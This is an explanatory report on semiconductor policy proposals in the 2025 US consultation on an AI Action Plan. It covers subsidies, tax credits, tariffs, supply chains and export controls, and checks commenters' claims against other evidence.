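# Chips and AI hardware in the 2025 US consultation on an AI Action Plan

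## What the government asked about chips, and who replied

On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, asked the public what the government should do to keep the United States ahead in artificial intelligence. It published a request for information (the RFI) in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at 90 FR 9088. Two weeks earlier, in Executive Order 14179, President Trump had given his advisers 180 days to write an "AI Action Plan", and OSTP wanted suggestions for it. "Hardware and chips" was first on the RFI's list of topics. Comments were due by 15 March. The government published 10,068 of them in April (the docket), and the White House published "America's AI Action Plan" (the Plan) on 23 July.

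### How an AI chip gets made

A chip, or semiconductor, is a small piece of silicon carrying up to billions of microscopic switches called transistors. Engineers design the circuit, then a factory called a fab makes many copies of it on a silicon wafer 8 to 12 inches wide. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive material and shine light through a kind of stencil to set the pattern. A thousand or more steps can follow. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, tests them and encloses them for use in devices. Different companies in different countries often do these jobs.

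The United States is strong in chip design but weak in manufacturing and packaging. Staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2026) gathered the figures for a hearing in April 2026. American firms took 46 percent of the world's chip-design revenue in 2022, but fabs in the United States had only 10 percent of world manufacturing capacity, down from 37 percent in 1990. The American share of assembly, testing and packaging was 5 percent in 2021. The committee staff add, citing the *New York Times*, that virtually all American-made chips go to Taiwan for packaging.

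An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known example. An accelerator needs advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Advanced logic is the processor itself, made with the smallest transistors a fab can produce, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates that business. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Advanced packaging joins the two into one closely connected unit. A fab in Arizona could therefore make excellent processors without producing an American accelerator, if the memory came from South Korea and the packaging happened in Taiwan. Memory is important enough that when President Trump put a tariff on a narrow group of AI chips in January 2026, he defined them by memory speed as well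 as processing performance.

The US government already had a chip program before the 2025 consultation. Congress created it in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2021 and funded it in 2022 through the CHIPS Act. The largest part was $39 billion for Commerce Department grants, loans and loan guarantees to companies that build, expand or modernize chip plants. The CHIPS Program Office, which runs this part, signs a preliminary memorandum of terms with a company before making a final award, so a company could have a publicly announced deal but no binding contract. Another $11 billion went to research under the Commerce Department, including the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a public-private research body. The CHIPS Act also created the Section 48D tax credit, originally worth 25 percent of a company's investment in a US chip or chip-equipment factory. Unlike the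 grants, which officials award selectively, the credit is available to any company that meets the conditions.

### Three words on a list

The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (RFI, 2025) fills less than two pages of the Federal Register. The foundation issued it for OSTP on behalf of NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. The RFI mentions chips only in the phrase "hardware and chips", the first item in an explicitly open-ended list of nineteen topics, or twenty if "risks" counts separately from "regulation and governance". The topic has no sub-questions or explanation, although two others have a short explanation in parentheses. The words "semiconductor", "manufacturing", "tariff" and "supply chain" do not appear in the notice.

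Procurement and export controls are separate items near the end of the list. Opponents of chip sales to China could comment under export controls, but anyone who wanted the government to finish paying for a fab had to assume that "hardware and chips" covered the request. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the American chip industry's trade group, read that phrase about as broadly as possible and wrote about research, design, manufacturing, production equipment and materials.

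Chips may come first in the list only because everything else in AI runs on them. The list runs roughly from physical things (chips, data centers, energy) to models, then to their uses, and then to law and diplomacy. If OSTP had wanted detailed advice on fabs, it could have asked for it, as other parts of the government did the same year. The White House budget office did so in a January notice on buying American-made chips, to which the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) also replied, and the Commerce Department did so in its tariff investigation under Section 232.

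Each person or institution could send one response of at most 15 pages in 12-point type. OSTP asked for the "highest priority" actions and encouraged respondents to make them "concrete". It told them to leave out confidential business information, since the government might post the responses online or release them under the Freedom of Information Act. That rule probably kept out useful evidence, especially on chips, because a company's best argument for a grant is often the gap between its costs in Arizona and its costs in Taiwan, and few companies would publish that.

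OSTP does not seem to have strictly enforced its 15-page limit. *Listening at Scale* (Meyers 2025), a Microsoft employee's analysis of the whole docket using AI models, found comments longer than 40,000 words, several times what would fit.

### Reuse without attribution

Every respondent also had to include a set statement agreeing that the government could reuse the contents of their response in the Plan and related documents "without attribution".

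OSTP was free to copy a sentence from a trade group's letter without naming the source, so it is very hard to trace any line of the Plan to a comment. A resemblance between the two suggests a link but doesn't prove it, because several respondents may have asked for the same thing, or an agency may already have been working on it. The lack of credit for an idea in the Plan doesn't show whether it came from a comment.

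The people who wrote the Plan have not linked its passages to particular comments. Dean Ball, who worked on it, made no such link when he thanked the thousands of commenters on the day it came out and called their input "essential", in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan*. In the same post, he gives more space to the federal agencies that reviewed the drafts, and says the document would have been "far weaker" without their input. A sentence about fabs could easily have come from the Commerce Department, which runs the CHIPS Act grants.

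An RFI also obliges the government to do less than a proposed regulation does. An agency that proposes a regulation must by law consider the comments before it issues the final version. OSTP also promised to consider the comments, but it had no draft for people to comment on and no duty to explain what it did with their advice.

Commenters' influence is hard to demonstrate even for regulations. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) review the research in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* and report that computational studies of large sets of comments find at best weak links between what commenters request and what the final rules contain. One scholar they cite examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment. Other researchers in the review, however, find that agencies do respond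 to the number and content of comments, and that businesses have more influence than most. All of this work relies on a written record linking comments to rules, which the Plan does not have. The Plan can only be compared with what commenters asked for and what the government was already doing before they wrote in.

In a notice in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 April, OSTP said it would draw on the comments for the government's strategic plan for AI research as well as for the AI Action Plan.

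### Who replied

When the White House announced the release of the docket, it listed "chip manufacturing and supply chain resilience" first among the topics commenters had raised. But most of the comments are from ordinary people objecting to AI, usually because of copyright.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a count of the submissions within days. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) found that 9,313 of the 10,068 submissions came from individuals. Around 95 percent of those dealt with AI and copyright, many of them with its effect on artists, and over 90 percent were extremely short and negative in tone. About 40 percent were anonymous or carried an obvious pseudonym. Meyers used a different method and found a similar pattern, with 86 percent of all responses rated negative. Those averaged 227 words.

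So most of the chip proposals are in the small remainder of submissions. IFP identified 721 submissions from organizations as most likely to contain real policy ideas. Just Security's list of respondents includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable, and think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security. The American chip companies Intel and Qualcomm also responded.

IFP used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the submissions and tag each with one or more of 20 topics. None of the topics it describes is specific to chips. Semiconductor manufacturing falls under "infrastructure", together with power generation, transmission lines, data centers, robotics and permitting reform. That tag covers 1,129 recommendations, nearly a quarter of the total, but IFP does not say how many of them concern chips. Adding other tags would not produce a count of chip proposals, because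 those tags also cover other subjects. "Export controls", with 194 recommendations, includes proposals for new limits on Nvidia's H20 chip, but also proposals about cloud computing customers. Some ideas for building security features into chips are under "security".

According to IFP, the chip recommendations shared a call for faster domestic production through targeted subsidies and "strategic tariffs", and for the Commerce Department to finalize its CHIPS Act awards. This is one of six themes that IFP lists under infrastructure, most of which are about energy, land and permits. The summary is useful but very brief, and it doesn't show how many respondents supported subsidies and how many supported tariffs. Many people could want one and oppose the other, because a subsidy makes a fab cheaper to build, while a tariff makes imported chips more expensive for anyone building a data center.

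### How far to trust the sorting

IFP's summary does not say how often its AI made mistakes, but other people who sorted comments in the same way did check.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used two AI models to label comments from the docket by type of institution and general outlook on AI. The models agreed about 99 percent of the time on type of institution and about 85 percent on outlook, which is harder to judge. Meyers compared six models on a sample of about 500 responses and chose two, because the one that was best at extracting recommendations was worse at judging tone and quality of argument. Another AI model did the grading, so this is not strong evidence. Tran and colleagues gave a model a task that sounds simpler, finding the citations in comments on AI policy, and checked its results against human work. Nearly a fifth of what it returned was wrong,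 and it missed between 10 and 19 percent of the citations, depending on their form. Errors of that size would not overturn IFP's broad picture, but they would matter for a small category like chips, where a few dozen wrong tags could change the result.

The choice of categories is a bigger problem than the errors. Carvão and colleagues sorted the docket into 16 comments from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", and discarded 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. Intel and Qualcomm count as Big Tech. Their instructions put every trade association in Civil Society, so the Semiconductor Industry Association belongs in the same group as thousands of illustrators. None of the available outlooks, such as "Accelerationist" and "National Security Hawk", fits a commenter whose main request is a bigger tax credit for fabs. One of the discarded comments, "Please bring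 some data centers to Utah!", offered little argument but made a clear request about where to build.

The IAPP, a professional association for privacy professionals, looked at the 755 comments that did not come from individuals. That number equals the total minus the 9,313 individuals IFP counted, but IFP's own figure for the remaining comments is 721, which leaves 34 submissions unexplained. The IAPP's analysts concluded that the Plan "goes further than the public sentiment that was expressed on semiconductor manufacturing". This is the only published comparison of the docket and the Plan that directly addresses chips, but the analysts give no count of chip comments and do not explain how they measured sentiment.

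The IAPP also writes that the Plan went beyond commenters' suggestions by promising faster permits for data centers and chip factories. That is hard to reconcile with IFP's finding that permitting reform and narrower environmental review were among the main infrastructure themes in the comments. Perhaps few of the commenters who asked for faster permits mentioned chip factories by name. An editor's note to an earlier article by Andrews discloses that the IAPP had filed a comment itself. The IAPP's analysis gives far more space to privacy, copyright and AI safeguards than to factories, and its judgment on chips is best treated as the impression of people who had read many comments but were mainly looking for other things.

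IFP's full set of recommendations is in a public, searchable database at aiactionplan.org. It sorts entries by topic, type of organization and the agency that would have to act, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025). Neither the topics nor the agency labels separate chip proposals from the rest. About 12 percent of recommendations were aimed at the Commerce Department, but Commerce handles export controls and AI standards as well as the CHIPS Act. The docket page at NITRD can filter responses only by type of respondent. Nobody appears to have published a count of the chip proposals. Making one would require going through the infrastructure entries by hand and deciding, for example, whether a request for cheaper electricity near a fab is about chips or about power.

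## Proposals to pay for chip factories: grants, tax credits and research

In its comment of 14 March 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) argued that chip factories need public money because chips are expensive to make in the United States. Before federal subsidies began, SIA wrote, building and operating a factory there cost 25 to 50 percent more than abroad, mainly because other governments subsidized theirs heavily. It blamed this gap for the fall in the American share of world chipmaking capacity from 37 to 10 percent. Most of its proposals would continue or extend support that the CHIPS Act already provided.

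### Checking the cost gap

These figures come from an interested party, since SIA's members account for 99 percent of US chip industry sales. SIA took both from studies it published with the Boston Consulting Group in 2020 and 2024. Official documents repeat the capacity figures without confirming them. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes the same fall, but the source in its footnote traces back to SIA.

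The cost gap is harder to check, because the companies that know what a fab costs also benefit from a large estimate. When the Commerce Department set the grants, it similarly thought applicants might understate their expected profits to win larger awards, according to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. So officials negotiated "upside-sharing" agreements on 27 of the first 40 projects, which require a company to give the government part of its profits if they pass a set threshold.

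Indirect evidence suggests that building in the United States is difficult. TSMC delayed its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough workers who knew how to install the equipment. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of federal money as early as June 2021, more than a year before the CHIPS Act became law. This suggests that companies respond to the prospect of a subsidy. Neither finding measures the gap, so the range of 25 to 50 percent remains the industry's own estimate.

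### Grants and their conditions

SIA mostly wanted the government to complete the grants it had already begun. It asked the Commerce Department to pay companies on the terms of their final awards and to speed up talks with those that had only preliminary agreements. It also asked officials to limit "requirements unrelated to U.S. economic and national security".

The Congressional Research Service reports that by the end of January 2025, the CHIPS Program Office had awarded 19 companies up to $30.7 billion for 40 projects. Another 12 companies had only preliminary agreements, worth about $1.6 billion in total, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed. The Commerce Department pays even signed awards in stages, as a company reaches agreed milestones in building and equipping its fab. The last of the projects should finish in 2033, so most companies would depend on officials who had not negotiated their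 deals.

Some evidence supports the complaint about slow awards. TSMC cited uncertainty over its CHIPS Act money as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab by at least a year. One applicant said in 2024 that getting an award had "taken much longer and been more complicated than expected". But companies waiting for money have a reason to blame the government for delays, and some also cited labor shortages or weak demand.

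SIA did not say which requirements it considered unrelated to security. Some likely candidates are in the law itself, which requires eligible companies to commit to investing in their workers and communities, including through paid training and programs that help economically disadvantaged people get jobs. President Biden added further aims in an executive order of August 2022, such as links with underserved regions. The Commerce Department then judged applicants partly on their hiring plans, services for employees and plans to buy from small or disadvantaged suppliers. Some of the resulting contracts oblige companies to take part in a federal apprenticeship program, and some included terms on childcare for employees.

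The Commerce Department can renegotiate contracts, but changing the law takes an act of Congress. By April 2026 the department had agreed with nine companies to amend their workforce terms. According to GAO, the changes included removing childcare requirements. It is debatable whether such terms are unrelated to economic security. SIA's own comment describes the shortage of skilled workers as a serious problem for the industry, and a training requirement addresses that shortage. The Congressional Research Service notes that judging applicants on fewer criteria could speed up reviews but weaken accountability and do less for Congress's other goals.

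On 4 March 2025, ten days before SIA filed its comment, President Trump told Congress to "get rid of" the CHIPS Act and use whatever money was left to reduce the debt. He said that the companies didn't spend the money on fabs and that tariffs would work better. His complaint about spending fits poorly with how the grants work, since the Commerce Department reimburses companies for investments they have already made.

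The letter SIA wrote for OSTP mentions "extended and expanded investment tax credits" and trade policy but not grants. SIA's requests on grants appear only in an appendix, which reproduces a policy agenda from January. SIA may have left grants out of the letter out of tact, or simply because the tax credit was worth much more to many of its members. Congress did not repeal the Act, and four months after the president's speech it made the tax credit more generous.

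Other commenters asked for grants more openly. Fuller, Dalmaso and colleagues wrote *NSF, OSTP, and NITRD NCO Request for Information* for CIRAT, an intelligence research center at Mercyhurst University in Pennsylvania. They wanted larger incentives for companies to open advanced fabs in the United States, with more grants, longer tax credits and easier access to capital. They also wanted state and local governments to lease land to chipmakers and train local workers. Their example was Intel's project in New Albany, Ohio. More public money would have made the fab there cheaper, but Intel also needed customers. A month before they wrote, Intel had postponed the fab's opening from 2026 to 2030, citing its own business needs and market demand.

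New York State defended the CHIPS Act in its comment and warned against cuts to research, according to Government Technology's *Govt., Industry Respond to Federal Info Request on AI Plan*. The state had a large stake in the outcome because six of its fab projects had won awards of up to $4.9 billion. *Strategic AI Action Plan for Sustaining U.S. AI Dominance*, by a college student (Plummer, 2025), also backed chip manufacturing under the Act. The Institute for Progress (2025), the think tank that later counted the comments in the docket, chose six areas for its own comment. They included data centers, skilled immigration and export controls, but not fab subsidies.

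### The Section 48D tax credit

A $10 billion qualifying investment earns a Section 48D tax credit of $3.5 billion at the current 35 percent rate, up from $2.5 billion at the original 25 percent rate.

For the largest companies, the tax credit can be worth much more than the grant. Intel won a $7.86 billion grant in 2024 and planned to claim a credit of up to 25 percent on more than $100 billion of investment, according to the Arizona Technology Council's *Intel Finalizes $7.86B Funding Award under U.S. CHIPS Act*. If all of that investment qualified at the full rate, the credit would exceed $25 billion, over three times the grant. Micron, which has about $6.4 billion in grants, plans to invest $200 billion in manufacturing and research and expects all its US investments to qualify for the credit.

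Companies can also combine a grant with the tax credit. Samsung's grant of about $4.7 billion covered 12.8 percent of its planned $37 billion investment in Texas, so a 25 percent credit on the full amount would have raised the public share to nearly 38 percent. GAO found that officials took the expected credit into account when they set the grants. Congress raised the credit to 35 percent after companies had signed for grants that officials had set assuming a 25 percent credit.

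A 25 or 35 percent credit would not necessarily close most of SIA's gap of 25 to 50 percent. The gap covers the cost of building and operating a fab, while the credit applies only to investment and does not directly reduce spending on wages, electricity or chemicals. The gap is also a percentage of the foreign cost, whereas the credit is a percentage of the American cost.

Suppose a fab would cost $10 billion to build abroad and another $10 billion to run for some years, and that both costs are higher in the United States by the same percentage. These are invented numbers, in billions of dollars:

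| | US costs 25% higher | US costs 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost abroad | 20 | 20 |
| Total cost in the United States | 25 | 30 |
| Extra cost of the US fab | 5 | 10 |
| Value of a 25% credit on construction | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Value of a 35% credit on construction | 4.4 | 5.3 |

The higher credit covers most of the difference in one case and about half in the other. A fab with higher running costs would have more of the difference left to cover.

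SIA wanted Congress to pass the STAR Act, which would extend the credit beyond 2026 and widen it to cover chip design and other research. It also wanted the credit to cover every stage of production, including making the purified silicon used in wafers. SIA cited a Commerce Department finding that only 27 percent of the world's chip design takes place in the United States, even though American firms earn nearly half the revenue. It also noted that China lets companies deduct 220 percent of their spending on chip research from their taxable income. A design credit could keep engineering jobs in the country, but it would also go to companies that own no factories, so it is a weak way to address a shortage of fabs.

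Congress changed the credit in July 2025, but not in the way SIA had asked. It raised the rate to 35 percent, which SIA's comment had not requested, and kept the rule that construction must begin by 31 December 2026. According to Brown on the engineering site Electronics360, another bill, the Building Advanced Semiconductors Investment Credit Act, would have raised the rate to 35 percent and also extended the credit for four years.

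The old 25 percent rate still applies to buildings and equipment that came into use by the end of 2025, according to GAO. A company that had been building a fab for years could therefore claim 35 percent on machines it started using in 2026, so part of the increase rewarded investments that companies had already decided to make.

SIA argued that extending the tax credit would be cheap, citing an estimate by Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation that ten more years would cost "only $8.445 billion". That estimate dates from May 2024 at the latest, when the rate was still 25 percent. At 35 percent, the credit for the same investments would cost about $11.8 billion, not counting any new investment the higher rate attracted.

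Even the original estimate looks low beside the industry's plans. At a credit rate of 25 percent, $8.4 billion pays for credits on about $34 billion of investment, while SIA says in the same comment that companies had already announced $540 billion. Timing may explain part of the gap, because fabs take years to build and many claims from an extension could fall after the period the estimate covers.

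By the summer of 2026 Congress had not extended the credit. In May 2025 SEMI (2025), the trade association for companies that supply chip factories with equipment and materials, welcomed a Senate bill to make clear that suppliers of critical materials qualify. In November SEMI (2025) backed a House version that would also extend the credit through 2031. SEMI (2026) was still asking for an extension in July 2026, and the Congressional Research Service listed it that month as one of Congress's options. In August GAO still said that companies had to break ground by the end of 2026 to get the credit.

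SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI, a buyer of chips, sent a letter to the White House on 27 October 2025 proposing that the 35 percent tax credit be extended to companies that build AI data centers. A subsidy for making chips in the United States would then also cover using them there, even if they were made in Taiwan.

### Research money and the NSTC

SIA asked the government to continue the CHIPS Act research programs and Congress to authorize more money for them after 2026. It also wanted higher budgets for the main federal science agencies, whose funding it said was more than $10 billion below the levels Congress had authorized. It suggested that the NSTC add technical centers for particular fields, such as memory chips. By SIA's own estimate, each federal dollar spent on chip research has added $16.50 to the US economy.

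People who wanted to keep the NSTC disagreed about who should set its agenda. SIA wanted the research programs to follow "industry priorities" and support the industry's own research roadmaps. In *Reforming the National Semiconductor Technology Center*, a rebuilding.tech policy proposal from outside the docket, Brady Helwig and Arrian Ebrahimi, a former SIA employee, argued that the center had moved too slowly because it tried to get companies to agree. They warned that if it came to depend on membership fees, it would end up doing contract research for large chipmakers and have little to offer startups.

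They wanted Congress to fund the center for another five years. Independent program managers would run its research, as they do at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk projects. A planned $500 million investment fund would lead investments in startups instead of following the big chip companies. Their model was Imec, a Belgian chip research center that received more than half its money from the Flemish government in its first decade. Under SIA's approach, chipmakers are more likely to use the research because they asked for it. But large companies can often pay for that kind of work themselves, which weakens the case for public funding.

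The Institute for Progress wanted the NSTC to work on the security of AI hardware. The center's members would agree on standard fixes for weaknesses in chips and servers, and the center would make the intellectual property widely available. All of these proposals assumed that the NSTC would survive, but the Commerce Department canceled the center's award later in 2025.

### Workers, chemicals and permits

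SIA's remaining requests concerned workers, and would cost less than subsidies but could affect how quickly a fab opens. SIA and the consulting firm Oxford Economics had projected that 67,000 of the chip industry's new jobs, or 58 percent, would go unfilled by 2030. SIA asked for more apprenticeships and university chip-design programs, and for a shorter wait for green cards. It wrote that foreign nationals make up about 60 percent of those earning advanced degrees in the technical fields the industry needs most. Crain (2025), writing for the National Association of Manufacturers, also asked for more skilled immigration and better technical training, but for manufacturing as a whole.

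When TSMC planned to bring specialists from Taiwan to its building site in Arizona, a council representing local construction unions objected. The two sides reached an agreement in December 2023. TSMC reportedly promised to support a training program, and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

Fabs also use specialized chemicals, and SIA asked for faster reviews of new ones under the Toxic Substances Control Act, with enough money for the Environmental Protection Agency to carry them out. It also wanted exemptions for essential uses of restricted substances, because finding and testing a substitute can take years or even decades. People who live near fabs may disagree. Residents of Peoria, Arizona, objected to a planned chip-packaging plant because they feared that industrial chemicals would get into the water supply.

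SIA's specific request on permits was about power lines, and the manufacturers' association also focused on energy projects. Neither made environmental permits for fabs a main demand, which may help explain why the IAPP thought the Plan went further than the comments on this point. Congress had already exempted some CHIPS Act projects from environmental review, but Micron's planned fab in Clay, New York, still needed a review because the company proposed to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands.

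## Proposals on supply chains, tariffs and foreign markets

A new fab in the United States would still depend on foreign suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), citing the consulting firm McKinsey, wrote in May 2025 that a fab uses more than 100 chemicals and materials, and that American suppliers cannot make enough of about 60 percent of the industry's critical inputs. Japanese companies make over 90 percent of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the circuit pattern, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy. The most critical printing machines come from Europe.

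Most packaging and memory production also takes place abroad. SIA estimated that the United States had about 2 percent of the world's advanced memory manufacturing and would have roughly 12 percent by 2035. AI servers also contain many cheaper, older types of chip, such as those that manage power. China's share of the capacity to make these older chips rose from 19 percent in 2015 to 33 percent in 2023.

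### Minerals, chemicals and sea lanes

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked the government to work with allied countries on "diverse and secure sourcing alternatives" for critical minerals and specialized chemicals. It also wanted trade deals that would give American chips preferential access to allied markets and attract investment from foreign chip companies to the United States.

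The case for new sources is strongest for minerals. In a letter to the White House budget office three days later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote that China produces 98 percent of refined gallium and 68 percent of refined germanium, both of which are used in chips. China restricted exports of the two metals in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. The United States refined less than 2 percent of the world's germanium in 2022 and produced no gallium. Mining more ore would not be enough, because the shortage is in refining. SIA gave the example of Australia, which mines more bauxite than any other country but lacks processing plants.

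Fuller and colleagues at CIRAT were more worried about shipping. They wanted the government to protect freedom of navigation and expand regional partnerships until American chip production grew. By their figures, Taiwan, South Korea, China and Japan account for 71.5 percent of chip manufacturing. Chinese ships were already harassing neighbors in the South China Sea. The proposal would not have helped with gallium, because keeping shipping routes open can't make a supplier sell.

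In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the nonprofit Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked agencies to identify critical hardware components that the United States should make at home, but it didn't name any. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) thought a fully American supply chain would cost too much, so it preferred to spread the dependence among friendly countries.

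### Who would buy the chips

SIA argued that companies will build fabs in the United States only if they can sell the chips abroad. It told OSTP that roughly 75 percent of the American chip industry's revenue comes from overseas customers, but two months later it gave the Commerce Department a figure of 70 percent.

Both figures cover sales by American companies, including many that own no fabs and have their chips made in Taiwan, so they don't show how much of an American fab's output would go abroad. ITIF's figures for individual companies help a little, since Intel, which does own American fabs, gets at least 75 percent of its revenue from abroad, compared with 53 percent for Nvidia. A fab has to run near full capacity to make money, and SIA says that recovering its cost can take ten years or longer. Losing a large foreign market could easily keep a fab from recovering that cost.

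The government could also buy more American chips. On 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the budget office had asked about this in a separate request for information (90 FR 3963). Unlike the RFI on the AI Action Plan, this one had numbered questions, in which the office asked what would persuade companies to use American-made chips, which types would be hardest to find and which raw materials were scarce. The office also described what the government buys, including about $10 billion of computer hardware in the previous year.

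SIA's reply is more specific than its comment to OSTP. American companies have 61.7 percent of the world market for analog chips, for example, but only 16.7 percent of the capacity to make them is in the United States. SIA said that some customers would gladly use American chips if the price and performance were right.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) estimates that direct government purchases account for only about 1.7 percent of industry revenue, or less than $2.3 billion. A government purchasing preference for American chips would therefore have to cover the chips inside computers and cloud services to make much difference. In its comment, SIA pointed to a Biden order that required AI companies with data centers on federal land to buy, or plan to buy, a share of their most advanced chips from American fabs. SIA wanted to extend the rule to other kinds of chips.

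SIA also asked the budget office to consider chips that American companies design but have made in allied countries. That is realistic, since American fabs can't meet the demand. But counting these chips would weaken the incentive to build more American fabs, because chips made in Taiwan would qualify too.

### How a chip tariff would work

IFP's summary of the docket mentions "strategic tariffs" as well as subsidies. SIA's comment asked for trade deals and did not propose a tariff. Commenters debated tariffs more fully in a separate consultation on chip imports, which the Commerce Department opened under Section 232 in April 2025, a month after comments on the AI Action Plan closed. Section 232 lets the president impose duties after the department investigates how imports affect national security, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* explains.

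A tariff would help an American fab by raising the price of imported chips. If an imported chip costs $100, a 25 percent tariff raises the price to $125, and an American fab whose costs are up to 25 percent higher can match it. That would only just cover the low end of the 25 to 50 percent cost gap SIA gave OSTP. (SIA's Section 232 comment cited the same 2020 study but gave 30 to 50 percent, comparing the United States with Asia.) The tariff also wouldn't help the fab's sales abroad. ITIF opposed high tariffs but conceded that they could "in theory" move some production to the United States over time. Buyers would pay more immediately, while a new fab can take five years to become fully operational.

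A tariff could also make the fab itself more expensive. SIA estimated that each 1 percent increase in duties on manufacturing inputs adds 0.64 percent to the cost of building a fab. At that rate, a 25 percent tariff on inputs would add 16 percent, or $1.6 billion for a $10 billion fab. That is nearly half the Section 48D credit on the original cost. If the extra spending also qualified for the credit, the credit would cover about a third of it.

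ITIF estimated that a 25 percent tariff on all chip imports would cost the US economy a cumulative $1.4 trillion over ten years. In its model, the tariff makes computers and other technology more expensive, so businesses buy less of it and become less productive. Importers would pay only about $155 billion in extra duty over the decade if chip imports stayed at their 2023 level of $61.9 billion, so nearly all of the estimated loss comes from the assumed effect on productivity. The effects ITIF describes also leave out any production that moves to the United States, which is the main reason for the tariff. The estimate is better evidence that the effects of chip tariffs spread through the economy than of how much the tariffs would cost.

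Other countries can retaliate, and China had already done so over earlier American tariffs. By mid-April 2025 it had raised its tariffs on American goods to 125 percent. It also announced that a chip's country of origin would be where its wafer was made, regardless of where the chip was packaged. A company selling chips in China was therefore worse off making them in Arizona than in Taiwan.

SIA wanted an agreement among chip-producing countries instead of a tariff. It cited as precedent a Section 232 case from 1986, when President Reagan negotiated limits on machine-tool imports and the government increased its support for American manufacturers. SIA said the American machine-tool industry would probably not exist today without those agreements, though one of the studies it cited, from 1994, is about the industry's decline. If there had to be a tariff, SIA wanted it to be narrow and phased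 in as new fabs opened. It also wanted refunds of the duty on imported parts that are later exported in American products.

### The tariff so far

In January 2026 President Trump imposed a narrow tariff, a 25 percent duty on certain advanced computing chips with exemptions for several uses. He said that broader tariffs might follow, along with a program to offset them for domestic manufacturers. SEMI (2026), the suppliers' trade group, welcomed the "targeted approach" and the rule it had asked for against stacking several tariffs on the same product.

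The exemptions matter more than the rate because they include chips for American data centers. Hsiao (2026) calculated in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country in the first half of 2026 with importers paying little or none of the tariff. This spares AI companies a large bill but gives the biggest buyers of AI chips no reason to prefer American ones. A review that could end the exemption was due on 1 July, but the government had not published it by late August, according to Stan (2026) in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

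Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 2 September that a broader tariff was coming. Reports differ on which companies would be exempt. Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes an exemption for companies that "commit to" manufacturing in the United States, so a company could avoid the tariff for years by promising to manufacture there. *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes relief for companies that manufacture in the United States.

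Some tariffs on related goods have gone ahead. In August Trump signed a 15 percent tariff on products derived from polysilicon, the purified silicon used in chips and solar panels (The Korea Times, *Trump signs proclamation imposing 15% tariff on polysilicon derivative products*, 2026). In November the US trade representative left chips out of new tariffs aimed at foreign overproduction because they already fall under Section 232, according to 안 (2026) in South Korea's *Electronic Times*. The broader chip tariff was still a threat in early December. Lee (2026) reported in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that the administration was using it to press Samsung and SK hynix, the two big South Korean memory makers, to produce more in the United States.

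### Export controls

The sharpest disagreement in the docket was over chip exports. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) accepted that some export controls are necessary but complained that chips had become "the primary – if not singular – target" of efforts to restrict AI. It blamed other companies as well as the government, citing the comment from the AI developer Anthropic in a footnote. SIA warned that foreign customers would turn to other suppliers and wanted the government to check whether past controls had worked. The Institute for Progress and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy wanted stronger enforcement and new limits on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The Institute for Progress calculated that smugglers could obtain 100,000 advanced chips by setting up 60 shell companies, each ordering just under the limit for small purchases. In *Response to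 RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, written for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2025) wanted looser limits for Gulf states in return for audits and tighter security.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The Institute for Progress conceded that broad bans drive customers away from American companies and encourage foreign competitors, so it proposed easier exports for chips with features that reveal their location. SIA's warning is probably weakest for China, which bought 31 percent of American chips in 2023. ITIF cites a report that Chinese officials had told telecom companies to replace foreign processors by 2027, so some of those sales would have disappeared anyway. But export controls can also keep factories from being built in the United States. According to Lee, SK hynix's subsidiary Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion in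 two memory plants in New York, but dropped them after struggling to get American approval to ship equipment to its plant in Dalian, China.

### The memory shortage of 2026

By the summer of 2026, these concerns could be checked against a real chip shortage. In *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter to four cabinet secretaries dated 1 July, SEMI wrote that AI data centers were using up the world's memory supply. Manufacturers were moving wafers from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, which left less for laptops, phones and cars. Memory output was on course to grow by 19 percent a year, which was not enough to meet demand. SEMI represents the companies that make and equip memory fabs, so it has an interest in presenting the shortage as a reason for more support. But it had little reason to invent the shift toward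 data centers, which is bad news for its members' other customers.

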